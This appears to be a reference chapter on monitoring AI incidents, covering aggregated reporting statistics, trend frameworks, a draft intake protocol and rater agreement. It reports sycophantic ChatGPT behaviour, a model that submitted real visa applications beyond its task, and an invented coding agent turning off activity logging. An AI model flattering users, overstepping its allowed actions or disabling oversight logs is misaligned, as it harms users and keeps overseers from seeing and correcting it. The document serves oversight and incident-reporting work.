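A dispatch code grades one call, but some faults become clear only when many people report the same thing. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began to complain online. The new version flattered people, validated conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. By 29 April OpenAI had withdrawn the update. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that one bad experience doesn't necessarily mean the system has a problem, but many similar ones might.

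These complaints spread because the fault seemed to affect everyone and the posts about it were funny or alarming. A fault that affects only a small group of users may never go viral. To find it, someone has to collect reports about the system and count them.

Fixed codes make reports easier to count. *Why and when citizens call for emergency help* covers 211,193 calls to Copenhagen's dispatch centre over two years. The codes show that overdose calls peak at night and traffic accidents at 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and the researchers suggest using such data to monitor disease. However, only 80% of the calls had a complete code, and 19% of those were coded "unclear problem", so fewer than two-thirds of all calls had a specific problem on record.

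### Comparing the people who report with the people who use the system

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find groups that a system harms more often than others. The method compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the people who dealt with the system. The database's operator sets a limit on overrepresentation in advance and raises an alarm once the reports show that a group has exceeded it.

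Suppose applicants over 50 make up 10% of the people whom a hiring program scores, and the limit is 1.5 times their share, or 15% of reports. If three of the first ten reports come from over-50s, their share is 30%, but that could easily be chance. Checking every group after every report also creates many opportunities for a false alarm. The simpler of the two tests that Dai and colleagues describe therefore adds a safety margin. It raises an alarm when the number of reports from a group exceeds

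t × β × p + ½ √(2.07 × t × ln(g × (2 + log₂ t)² / α))

Here t is the number of reports so far, β the chosen factor (1.5), p the group's share of the population (10%) and g the number of groups. The last term, α, is the accepted chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. With ten groups and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the formula gives these results for the over-50s:

| Reports so far | Expected from over-50s (10%) | At the limit (15%) | Needed for an alarm |
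|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 200 | 20 | 30 | 61 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 300 | 401 |

With 20 reports, over-50s would have to send in nearly two-thirds of them to set off the alarm. With 2,000, a fifth is enough.

In the other test, an imaginary gambler starts with one coin and bets that the group's share is above the limit. The gambler wins some money on each report from the group and loses some on every other report. If the share is within the limit, the gambler can't expect to profit, so a large fortune is evidence that the share is above it. In the hiring example, the alarm would go off at 100 coins. This test usually needs fewer reports than the formula above.

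An alarm shows that a group is overrepresented among the reports, but not necessarily that it is harmed more often, because some groups may be more willing to complain. If a group reports its harms at most 1.25 times as readily as average, an alarm at a factor of 1.75 means that its risk is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 divided by 1.25). But if over-50s reported twice as readily as other applicants, an alarm at 1.5 would not show that they were harmed more often.

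### Testing the method on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues applied their tests to US reports of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set the factor at 2. The betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk.

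This is an impressive result from so few reports, but the method only identified who was at risk of myocarditis. The researchers already knew to look for that side effect, and they suggest that early case studies would have led a database administrator to look for it too.

The second example combined real mortgage decisions from 2019 at three large American lenders with simulated complaints. The harm was being refused a mortgage despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. When the applicants with the healthiest finances were the most likely to complain, the betting test took an average of 638 reports to raise an alarm at a factor of 1.2. The groups it flagged first had, on average, 1.70 times the usual risk. At a factor of 1.8, the test took more than 16,000 reports.

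The researchers also simulated the reverse, with most complaints coming from people whose finances were weak. The betting test then raised its alarm sooner, and the flagged groups' risk was still 1.65 times the average. But a faster, approximate version of the formula, at a factor of 1.6, flagged groups whose average risk was only 1.05 times the usual. With some tests, then, poorly founded complaints can trigger an alarm about a group whose risk is barely higher than usual.

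### Comparing one complaint with the others

Drug-safety monitors can also compare how often a complaint appears in reports about one drug and in reports about others, which is useful when nobody knows how many people took the drug. Suppose a regulator has 500 reports about a new drug, and 30 of them (6%) mention liver damage. If 2% of reports about all other drugs mention it, the regulator would expect 10 such reports about the new drug and has three times that number.

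This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that the drug damages 6% of patients' livers or triples the risk. A regulator could compare chatbots the same way, by checking whether encouragement of self-harm makes up an unusually large share of the complaints about one of them. The comparison works only if people code both sets of reports by the same rules, which a fixed script would help them do.

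The ratio can also change for unrelated reasons. If half of the 500 reports were about nausea and the manufacturer fixed that, the next batch might contain 30 liver reports out of 250. The share of liver reports would double to 12% without any increase in liver damage.

### Separating harm from use

None of these comparisons shows whether a harm is becoming more common. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on how likely people are to notice and report harm, how much they use the system, and how often each use causes harm. If the count doubles, any of the three could have doubled.

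The framework starts with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. An analyst then estimates the number of harmful events and the amount of use in two periods, and divides events by use to get the harm per use. The two trends determine the category.

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Escalating: urgent attention | Mitigating: monitor closely |
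| Use falling | Concentrating: targeted measures | Receding: continue the current strategy |

The fifth category, unclassifiable, is for cases where the analyst can't establish one of the trends. The analyst attaches an uncertainty factor to each estimate. For example, an estimate of 4 million with a factor of 2 means a likely range of 2 to 8 million. A computer draws many random values from these ranges and calculates a weight for each category. Changes of less than about 5% count as unclassifiable.

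### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues used the framework to study how often chatbots in 2024 and 2025 encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with Americans seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

Incident databases were little help. A search of the OECD's monitor found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so it can count a later article about the same death as a new incident.

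Mengesha and colleagues therefore based their estimates mainly on OpenAI's published figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to all American chatbot users, whom they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They used OpenAI's tests to estimate that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

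| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesirable response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesirable response | 60% | 33% |

The framework puts this case under "mitigating", with a weight of 59%. "Unclassifiable" gets 32% and "escalating" 10%.

The label sounds more reassuring than the numbers, because the estimated number of bad conversations still rose by two-thirds. The improvement also comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations, whose results the researchers applied to every company's chatbots. Character-chat platforms, which are popular with teenagers, could therefore have become more dangerous without changing the result.

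Annual totals also hide the rise and fall within 2025. On the researchers' assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week went wrong in January 2024 and about 29,000 in December 2025. The weekly number climbed until the middle of 2025, which raised the annual total, and then newer models brought it down. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

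The answer is clearer for self-driving cars, where the data are better. American companies must report certain crashes involving these cars, and the number of reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. "Mitigating" gets a weight of 91% here, although the 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated.

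### What severity weights change

The crash count gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a death. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues tried weighting 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated from July 2014 to February 2025.

| Severity | Weight | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 |
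| Severe | 50 | 0 |

The plain monthly count showed no clear trend (p = 0.775). The weighted series rose somewhat, but the rise was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.078). Abraham and colleagues think incidents may be growing more serious even though their number is stable.

They also warn that their severity ratings come from a database field about the impact on national security. The field rates only three incidents as "substantial", which gives them a weight of 10. One of these is an allegation that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Two well-known deaths, in a Tesla in 2016 and in a collision with an Uber test car in 2018, aren't among the three, so each can have had a weight of 3 at most. A trend based on these weights is therefore a very poor measure of physical danger. The researchers recommend a standard scale of crash injuries instead.

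Publicity distorts the series too. The researchers compared the database, which relies mostly on news, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. The two monthly counts had only a weak correlation (0.12) from 2019 to early 2025. After the robotaxi company Cruise paused its operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell to almost zero, but the news-based measure rose because of the media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but someone relying on the news could have concluded that the danger was growing just after Cruise had paused its operations.

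### Raising an alarm when a rate leaves its expected range

Some harms, such as the psychological harm that chatbots do across a large population, are standing conditions, with no distinct incident to mark their start or end. Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring for these harms. Financial firms already monitor fraud this way. They expect some losses at all times, compare their actual losses with a baseline, and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance.

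Companies would first have to agree on categories. OpenAI's figures on users with mental-health warning signs and Anthropic's on conversations that might distort a user's view of reality overlap, but nobody can add or compare them. Companies would then have to measure these categories continuously, because their current figures are one-off research results. Nobody can set sensible limits until that is done. Gomez and colleagues suggest three kinds of alarm: a spike above the baseline, a sustained increase over a set period, and a rate that crosses a fixed threshold.

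Suppose a company checks a random million conversations every week and normally finds 700 with signs of a crisis. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 26, so a week with 850 would clearly be unusual. A slow increase is harder to catch. If the rate grew by 1% a week, it would double in 16 months, but no single week would stand out when compared only with the one before. An alarm for sustained increases would catch this.

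A fixed threshold is useful when the rate is steady but too high. The Bank of England requires firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable, however often disruptions normally happen. For chatbots, someone would have to decide whether OpenAI's estimated rate, 0.07% of weekly users, would be acceptable if it stayed the same. Gomez and colleagues warn that without shared rules, developers will set different baselines.

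Public incident data are too sparse for this kind of monitoring. In the self-driving series, 57% of months had no incidents, so going from one incident to two in a month means very little. Developers have far more data, but Gomez and colleagues expect that several of them will probably need to combine their data to get reliable baselines.

### Combining incidents that share a cause

An EU rule requires financial firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. Suppose a faulty update causes three outages at a bank, each affecting 40,000 different clients. No single outage reaches the threshold of 100,000 clients, but together they affect 120,000. The rules also set thresholds for the share of users affected (10%) and the number of EU countries involved (two).

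Combining reports takes no statistics, but whoever does it has to distinguish related incidents from duplicate reports. Two wrong doses recommended by the same faulty program are two harms that belong together, but a nurse and a relative who report the same wrong dose are describing one harm.

### Harms that nobody reports

Victims often don't report harm. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a consumer organisation. If that share stays constant, analysts can still follow the trend, because the same proportion of cases is missing from each period. But if a publicity campaign doubled the share, complaints would double without any additional fraud.

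The researchers could not classify the trend in deepfake investment scams. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, up from 48,000 the year before, but nobody knows how many people the scammers approached or how many of the scams used AI.

Public posts can reveal changes in use, but not how common they are. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support appeared to grow substantially after GPT-4o was released in May 2024. Someone could have spotted this almost as it happened, but they would have needed OpenAI's usage data to work out what share of users it involved.

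The hiring program would be even harder to catch. If applicants over 50 don't know that software scored them, they may send in fewer than 10% of the reports even though the program rejects them unfairly. Comparing reporters with applicants would then never raise an alarm.

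## What would a scripted protocol for AI incident reports ask?

The protocol below is an example written for this reference, not an existing standard. Nobody has tested it, and its time limits and cut-offs are guesses that specialists would need to correct.

The draft assumes a public office that takes reports from anyone, by phone or online. Its call-takers have no technical or medical training, but a duty officer is available day and night and can reach specialists. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) proposes an ombudsman who would similarly accept reports from companies and citizens, including by WhatsApp and in regional languages. The American government has so far focused on reports from companies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a White House task force put a senior defence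 official in charge of designing a process for AI labs to report incidents.

### A code with four parts

Each report gets a code such as 1-NOW-O-2. The first part is the type of complaint, numbered from 1 to 6. The second is how soon someone has to act, which also decides who owns the report.

| Speed | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|
| NOW | Duty officer | Within 15 minutes, phones someone who can reduce the danger, and keeps the report until that person agrees to take over |
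| DAY | Specialist on call | Contacts the reporter and whoever runs the system the same day, then decides whether to change the code |
| WEEK | Case analyst | Within five working days, looks for similar reports and asks for records |
| LOG | Records editor | Files the report and includes it in a monthly count |

The third part is the expertise that the first responder needs:

- O: an operator who can switch the system off or restrict it
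- H: a doctor, nurse or mental-health specialist
- E: an engineer or security specialist
- R: a rights analyst who can compare decisions about many people
- G: general staff

Speed and expertise are separate for the same reason as on the dispatch grid.

The last part is how certain it is that the reported event happened. A 0 means the reporter can't say how they know, a 1 means they heard it from someone else or worked it out, a 2 means they saw it or have a record of it, and a 3 means someone else has confirmed it.

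The certainty of a report affects what the owner does first, such as checking a rumour before acting on it, but never lowers the speed of the response. Raju and Ravindran also want analysts to set priorities by impact and severity alone, regardless of the evidence. However, they count the report's "veracity" towards severity, so a poorly documented report could still get a lower priority.

*Report Credibility*, guidance from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, takes a similar view. CERT/CC's analysts start by presuming that a report is credible, because a little wasted work is better than rejecting a real problem. They also keep the question of whether the flaw exists separate from the reporter's claims about what it could do.

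The same guidance lists warning signs that would work badly here, such as a report that rambles or lacks the detail needed to reproduce the problem. These signs are reasonable for judging security researchers' reports, but a frightened relative's account will often show both.

### Six questions for every reporter

The call-taker reads out the same six questions each time, and "don't know" is always an acceptable answer.

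| Question | What the answer decides | If the reporter doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Is anyone in danger right now?" | Yes means NOW | DAY or faster |
| 2. "Is the system still running?" | Whether an operator has to stop it | Counts as running |
| 3. "What did you see or hear?" | The type of complaint | Type 6 (unclear) |
| 4. "How do you know?" | The certainty number | Certainty 0 |
| 5. "Who else could this happen to?" | Whom the owner may need to warn | Counts as affecting others |
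| 6. "Can you keep the messages, screenshots or logs?" | Where the evidence is | The call-taker asks whoever runs the system to keep its records |

If someone's life is in danger, the reporter should hang up and phone the emergency services first.

People reporting an incident describe what they saw, and aren't asked to judge whether it was serious or whether AI caused it. A daughter who sees the dose on her father's phone and sees him collapse can't know whether the software miscalculated or a nurse typed in the wrong weight, and nobody needs to know that before warning other patients.

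The call-taker doesn't ask about intent either. Gomez and colleagues also leave it out of their flowchart, along with novelty and the sector affected, and point out that countries must report certain outbreaks whether they are natural or deliberate. Unlike their flowchart, the draft leaves the question of whether AI was a cause for the owner to deal with later, because a call-taker who had to answer it could discard an urgent report for lack of evidence.

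### Six types of complaint

The call-taker uses the answer to question 3 to choose a type. If two types fit, the one higher in the table takes priority.

| Type | Complaint | Starting speed | First responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physical injury, or an instruction or result that could cause one | DAY, or NOW if someone has died or gone to hospital and the system may still be running | O, or H once the system is off |
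| 2 | A change in someone's beliefs, mood or behaviour while using a chatbot | DAY | H |
| 3 | A system did something that nobody asked for, or got around a limit | DAY | O, or E once the system is off |
| 4 | Fraud, fake images or exposed private data | DAY | E |
| 5 | Unfair decisions about jobs, loans, housing or benefits | WEEK | R |
| 6 | Unclear | WEEK | G |

Later answers can raise the starting speed. The call-taker may lower it to LOG only if nobody is in danger, the system is off and can't affect anyone else. A report with a "don't know" to question 2 or 5 can't go straight to LOG, because the Copenhagen evidence shows that an unclear problem is not necessarily a mild one.

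### Key questions for two types

A full protocol would have key questions for every type. These are the ones for type 2, written for a relative or friend of the chatbot's user.

| Question | If yes | If the reporter doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Has the person talked or written about dying, or about hurting anyone?" | NOW | NOW |
| B. "In the past week, have they stopped sleeping, eating or taking a prescribed medicine?" | One warning sign | The specialist asks again that day |
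| C. "Have they suddenly left a job, given away money or gone somewhere unexpected?" | One warning sign | The specialist asks again that day |
| D. "Are they under 18, or already getting treatment for their mental health?" | One warning sign | The specialist asks again that day |
| E. "Do you know which chatbot it is, and the account name?" | The specialist can ask the company to check the account | The specialist asks the family to look for it |

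Two warning signs raise the speed to NOW. Question D is a crude way of allowing for vulnerable users, as Gomez and colleagues recommend.

The key questions for type 3 are mainly for engineers and other people who work with the system.

| Question | Effect of the answer | If the reporter doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A. "What did the system do that nobody asked it to do?" | The call-taker records the reporter's own words | The call-taker asks what changed, and when |
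| B. "Has anyone tried to stop it, and did it stop?" | If it stopped, the speed stays at DAY | Counts as not stopped |
| C. "Can it reach the internet, other computers or customers' data?" | Yes means NOW, unless it has stopped | Counts as yes |
| D. "Do the records differ from what the system told you?" | If yes, an engineer from outside the team investigates | The engineer compares them |
| E. "Is there a log that the system can't change?" | If yes, the reporter saves a copy | Certainty can't reach 3 until someone finds independent evidence |

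Questions B and C together resemble an always-escalate trigger for loss of control, but the reporter only has to say whether somebody tried the off switch and what the system is connected to, without having to decide whether anyone has "lost control".

CERT/CC's *Tree Customization* warns that each added question gives an analyst more information to gather. One of CERT/CC's early decision trees for software flaws had 225 rows but only four possible outcomes.

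### Four invented reports

The first report is from a woman whose father went to hospital after an app told him to take too much insulin. The second is from the sister of a man who has become absorbed in conversations with a chatbot. In the third, an engineer has found that a coding agent switched off logging on a company server. The last is an anonymous complaint, sent through a web form, about a retailer's hiring.

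| | Insulin app | Chatbot | Coding agent | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Danger now? | Don't know: her father is in hospital, but other patients use the app | Don't know | No | No |
| 2. Still running? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Don't know |
| 3. What happened? | It recommended 40 units instead of 4; he took them and collapsed | Her brother says the chatbot has chosen him for a secret mission | The agent turned off the server's activity log | "Nobody my age ever gets an interview" |
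| 4. How do you know? | She has a screenshot | She has read some of the messages | The settings history shows the change | Friends said so |
| 5. Who else? | Other patients at the clinic | Don't know | Other teams with the same agent | Anyone over 50 who applies |
| 6. Records? | Yes | Yes, she can photograph them | Yes | Don't know |
| **Code** | **1-NOW-O-2** | **2-DAY-H-2** | **3-NOW-O-2** | **5-WEEK-R-1** |

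The insulin report needs no key questions. Someone has gone to hospital and the app is still running, so the speed is NOW, much as a call-taker can send an ambulance to a cardiac arrest after the opening questions. The duty officer phones the clinic and the company that runs the app, and asks them to suspend its recommendations. The officer also asks them to tell patients to check their next dose with a nurse, because patients who suddenly lose the app might guess it. These calls require phone numbers that someone will answer. Raju and Ravindran recommend setting up direct contacts with the organisations that run AI systems.

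For the chatbot report, the call-taker goes through the type 2 questions.

| Key question | The sister's answer |
|---|---|
| A. Dying or hurting anyone? | No, she asked him last night |
| B. Stopped sleeping, eating or taking medicine? | Yes, he has been awake for three nights |
| C. Left a job, given away money or gone somewhere? | No |
| D. Under 18 or in treatment? | No, he is 34 and has never had treatment |
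| E. Which chatbot and account? | She knows the chatbot but not the account name |

He has one warning sign, so the speed stays at DAY and a mental-health specialist phones his sister that day. If he had also quit his job, or if his sister hadn't known the answer to question A, the speed would have been NOW. The specialist may conclude that he was already becoming ill and that the chatbot had little to do with it, which would matter to the company but wouldn't change his need for the phone call.

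The engineer's answers to the type 3 questions raise the speed from DAY to NOW.

| Key question | The engineer's answer |
|---|---|
| A. What did it do? | Turned off activity logging at 2:10 a.m. while trying to speed up some tests |
| B. Has anyone stopped it? | Nobody has tried |
| C. What can it reach? | The internet, to download software |
| D. Do the records differ from its account? | Don't know |
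| E. Is there a log it can't change? | Yes, the company's firewall keeps one |

NOW is reasonable even when there is no known harm, because the duty officer only has to find the person on call and ask them to pause the agent. A reporting law might not require such a report. California officials said that even OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

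A real incident from 2026 would also have been type 3. According to Hoefer, Anthropic told a model to fill out a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. An employee who noticed the first one could have answered no to the question about danger. But the model could reach the internet, so the speed would have been NOW until someone stopped the model.

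The hiring complaint is the hardest to act on. A friend's remark is weak evidence, and the reporter left no contact details. The analyst can look for other complaints about the retailer and ask it how many applicants over 50 it interviewed. A faster first response would hardly help, because the analyst needs data on many applicants.

It is more important that the complaint reaches someone who can investigate it. When state auditors tested the complaint system for New York City's law on automated hiring tools, the city's 311 hotline misrouted 75% of their test calls away from the responsible agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had also reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 in the same set. Even a perfect bias audit might not have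 settled this complaint, since the law requires employers to compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age.

### New facts about the coding agent

Forty minutes after the engineer's report, the operator on call pauses the agent, cancels its passwords and confirms that it has stopped. The firewall log shows that the agent downloaded only ordinary testing software while the activity log was off.

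The answer to question B is now yes, so the code changes from 3-NOW-O-2 to 3-DAY-E-3. The speed falls because the danger has fallen. Reduced danger is also the only reason Clawson and Dernocoeur accept for sending a lower response than the code recommends. The expertise needed changes because the next job is finding out why the agent turned off the log. The certainty rises because the operator has confirmed the engineer's account.

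The record keeps both codes, with the time of each answer. The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2022) recommends timestamping answers about whether attackers are exploiting a software flaw, because the situation often changes. Without the first code, a later reviewer would see a well-documented report about a stopped agent and might wonder why the duty officer had woken someone.

### When is a doubtful report worth escalating?

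The draft treats "don't know" as a yes for some questions and only as a reason to ask again for others. The script's writers can choose between these by comparing how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

Let p be the probability that a doubtful report involves serious harm. F is the cost of escalating when there is no such harm, and M is the cost of missing it, each compared with making the right decision. Escalating wastes F in the share of cases that are harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Not escalating has an expected cost of p × M. Escalation is the better choice when

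p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, and therefore

p > F / (F + M)

Doctors use the same rule to decide on treatment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's original version, which is to treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with M and H with F gives the formula above.

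The threshold can be very low or very high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, the idea also covers decisions about whether to refer a patient to a higher level of care, which are similar to decisions about whether to escalate a report.

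Suppose the sister had answered "don't know" to the question about dying or hurting anyone. Escalating would mean an immediate phone call from a specialist. If the office thinks missing someone in danger is 50 times as bad as making a needless call, then F is 1, M is 50 and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If follow-up has shown that 5% of such answers involve someone in real danger, the risk is above the threshold, so "don't know" should mean NOW.

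This is because phoning everyone in 100 such reports would mean 95 needless calls, for a total penalty of 95, compared with 250 for phoning nobody and missing five people in danger.

The threshold is higher for a police visit. If a needless visit does 20 times as much harm as a needless call, F is 20 and the threshold is 20/70, or about 29%. The true threshold would be higher still, because the phone call would already have protected some of the people in danger, making M smaller. At 5%, the office should phone but not send the police, a middle option that OpenAI did not have in the Tumbler Ridge case.

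Nobody yet has the follow-up data that would supply the 5%, so a new office would have to start with guesses and correct them. F grows when staff are busy, because other people wait while a specialist makes 95 needless calls. The value of M is partly a moral choice. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds determine which harms get attention, and that they suit deaths and property damage better than harms that are diffuse or build up slowly. An office could easily set M too low for unfair hiring because nobody knows how to put a number on that harm.

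Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same risk twice. If p is the chance that the brother is in danger, M should be the average loss when someone in danger gets no call, which already accounts for the many who come to no harm. If p is the chance that he will die without help, M should be the full loss from a death that the call would prevent. Using the small chance of death for p and the average loss for M would account for the survivors twice and set the threshold too high.

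They also apply the rule to cases where no further test is available. A call-taker who still has the sister on the phone should first ask whether she can go and talk to her brother.

### Decision trees for software flaws

The closest published schemes to this draft are decision trees from computer security, where organisations receive more reports of flaws than they can deal with at once. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, and the combination of answers leads to an action.

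CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* has a tree for new reports. The analyst answers seven questions:

- whether the report is already public
- whether the reporter has contacted the supplier
- whether the report is credible
- whether more than one supplier is involved
- whether the suppliers are responding
- how useful the flaw is to an attacker
- whether it significantly affects public safety

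CERT/CC can decline a report, track it without taking action, or coordinate a response, for example by notifying suppliers or reproducing the flaw.

An AI office should not copy CERT/CC's first question, which is whether the report is already public. If it is, CERT/CC declines the report under 88 of the 96 possible combinations of other answers and coordinates a response under the remaining eight. This may suit a centre that exists to bring researchers and suppliers together, but an AI office with the same rule would turn away most reports about a chatbot whose dangers had been in the news.

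CISA uses a decision tree to decide how quickly to fix a security flaw. The analyst considers whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much it would affect essential work and public well-being. The answers determine a grade, and each grade specifies an action and the level of staff involved, as in the draft.

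| Grade | Who deals with it | When to fix the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Track | No action needed yet | At the normal time for updates |
| Track* | Staff watch more closely for changes | At the normal time for updates |
| Attend | Supervisors | Sooner than normal |
| Act | Supervisors and leaders | As soon as possible |

Only four of the 36 combinations of answers lead to Act, and all four require that attackers are already using the flaw. A dangerous flaw that nobody has exploited can be rated no higher than Attend. CISA's tree therefore shares, in a milder form, the problem with laws that wait for confirmed harm. The tree's scale for public well-being is also weakest on psychological harm, which has no entry at the highest level.

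Neither tree has a "don't know" option. CISA's analysts instead choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. *Likely Decision Points and Relevant Data*, which explains the reasoning behind such trees, argues that an "unknown" option lets designers hide their assumptions in whatever follows from it. That criticism is fair if a form gives "unknown" a low priority without saying so. The draft states what follows from each "don't know" to avoid this problem. An analyst studying a software flaw can also consult databases and threat reports, whereas a worried sister who had to choose between yes and no would be guessing. Forcing her to choose would also prevent the office from learning how often "don't know" turned out to mean yes, which it needs for the formula.

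CERT/CC's tree also shows how easily a script's rules can conflict. According to the tree's explanation, CERT/CC declines any report that isn't credible. But the report isn't credible in four of the eight combinations that lead CERT/CC to coordinate a response to a public report. Anyone writing a script should check the combinations for results that make no sense.

The draft protocol would lead to the wrong response in at least one case. Suppose software wrongly stops a man's disability benefit, and he ends up in hospital because he can't afford to heat his home. Physical injury takes priority over unfair decisions, so his report is type 1, and if the software is still running, the report's code begins 1-NOW-O. The duty officer would then try to get someone to switch off the benefits system, but the man needs a caseworker who can restart his payments.

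## Would different people, or language models, grade the same report alike?

Every call-taker who followed the draft correctly would send the wrong first responder to the man who lost his disability benefit. A script can also fail when two call-takers give the same report different codes, so how fast someone gets help depends on who answers.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two graders read the same 100 reports and mark each one urgent or not urgent.

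| | B: urgent | B: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| A: urgent | 10 | 10 |
| A: not urgent | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 reports, but some of that is luck. Each grader marked 20% of the reports urgent. If they had picked those reports at random, they would both have said "urgent" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "not urgent" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 32% that they achieved:

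κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common but arbitrary convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

The correction matters most when serious reports are rare. If each grader marks only two of the 100 reports urgent, and they choose different ones, they still agree on 96% of the reports. Their kappa is about −0.02, because they never agree that a report is urgent.

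For a scale with several steps, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a disagreement between NOW and LOG, which are three steps apart on the draft's scale, counts nine times as much as one between NOW and DAY, which are one step apart.

No version of kappa shows that the graders are right. Two people who both ignore psychological harm will agree with each other very well.

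### What is known about AI incidents

Searches up to early December 2026 found only one direct test of whether people agree on how severe an AI incident was. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents and rated the severity of each incident for ten kinds of harm. They used the same instructions as the tracker's language model. Their weighted kappa over the 100 severity ratings was 0.31, which indicates only fair agreement. They agreed more on the risk level under the EU's AI Act, with a kappa of 0.56, but that figure comes from just ten ratings.

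The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a joint answer for every rating, and MIT compared eight language models with those answers. Several models matched or beat 0.31 on severity with their original instructions. On the EU risk level, four of the eight did worse than chance. After the team rewrote the instructions, Opus 4.6 reached the human figure on all the scales. The team tested it on the same ten incidents they had used to improve the instructions, so the result may not hold for new ones.

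Saying that the models are as good as the experts is a modest claim, because the experts agree so little. The comparison also favours the models. The human figure compares one reviewer with the other, whereas each model was compared with the reviewers' joint answers, and their discussion had probably removed some careless ratings. A model may also rate the same incident differently each time. Haiku 4.5 was among the three strongest models on severity, but when it rated the same incidents three times, it was the least consistent of the eight, averaging 69% over all the scales, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6.

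The tracker's website now describes the model's agreement with expert consensus as "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts", with an article to follow. For severity, that could still mean a kappa of about 0.3. The pilot covered only ten harm categories, and MIT now uses 13.

People agree more on narrower questions. Mengesha and colleagues had three people decide whether incidents matched their question about injuries from self-driving cars, and four people decide the same for a question about chatbots and self-harm. The average kappa between two people was 0.56 for the cars and 0.68 for the chatbots. The average between the model and a person was 0.69 for the cars and 0.81 for the chatbots. The raters also recorded severity, but the paper doesn't report how well they agreed on it.

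### National officials and the outbreak rules

Public health has a better test of the same problem, based on the two-of-four rule for reporting outbreaks under the International Health Regulations. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, sent ten invented events to the 193 national offices that handle these reports, and 142 replied. Seven experts judged the same events separately, and an answer counted as correct if at least five experts gave it.

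| | Events the experts would report (5) | Events they would not report (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Offices that agreed with the experts, median | 82% | 51% |
| Range | 76–91% | 42–60% |

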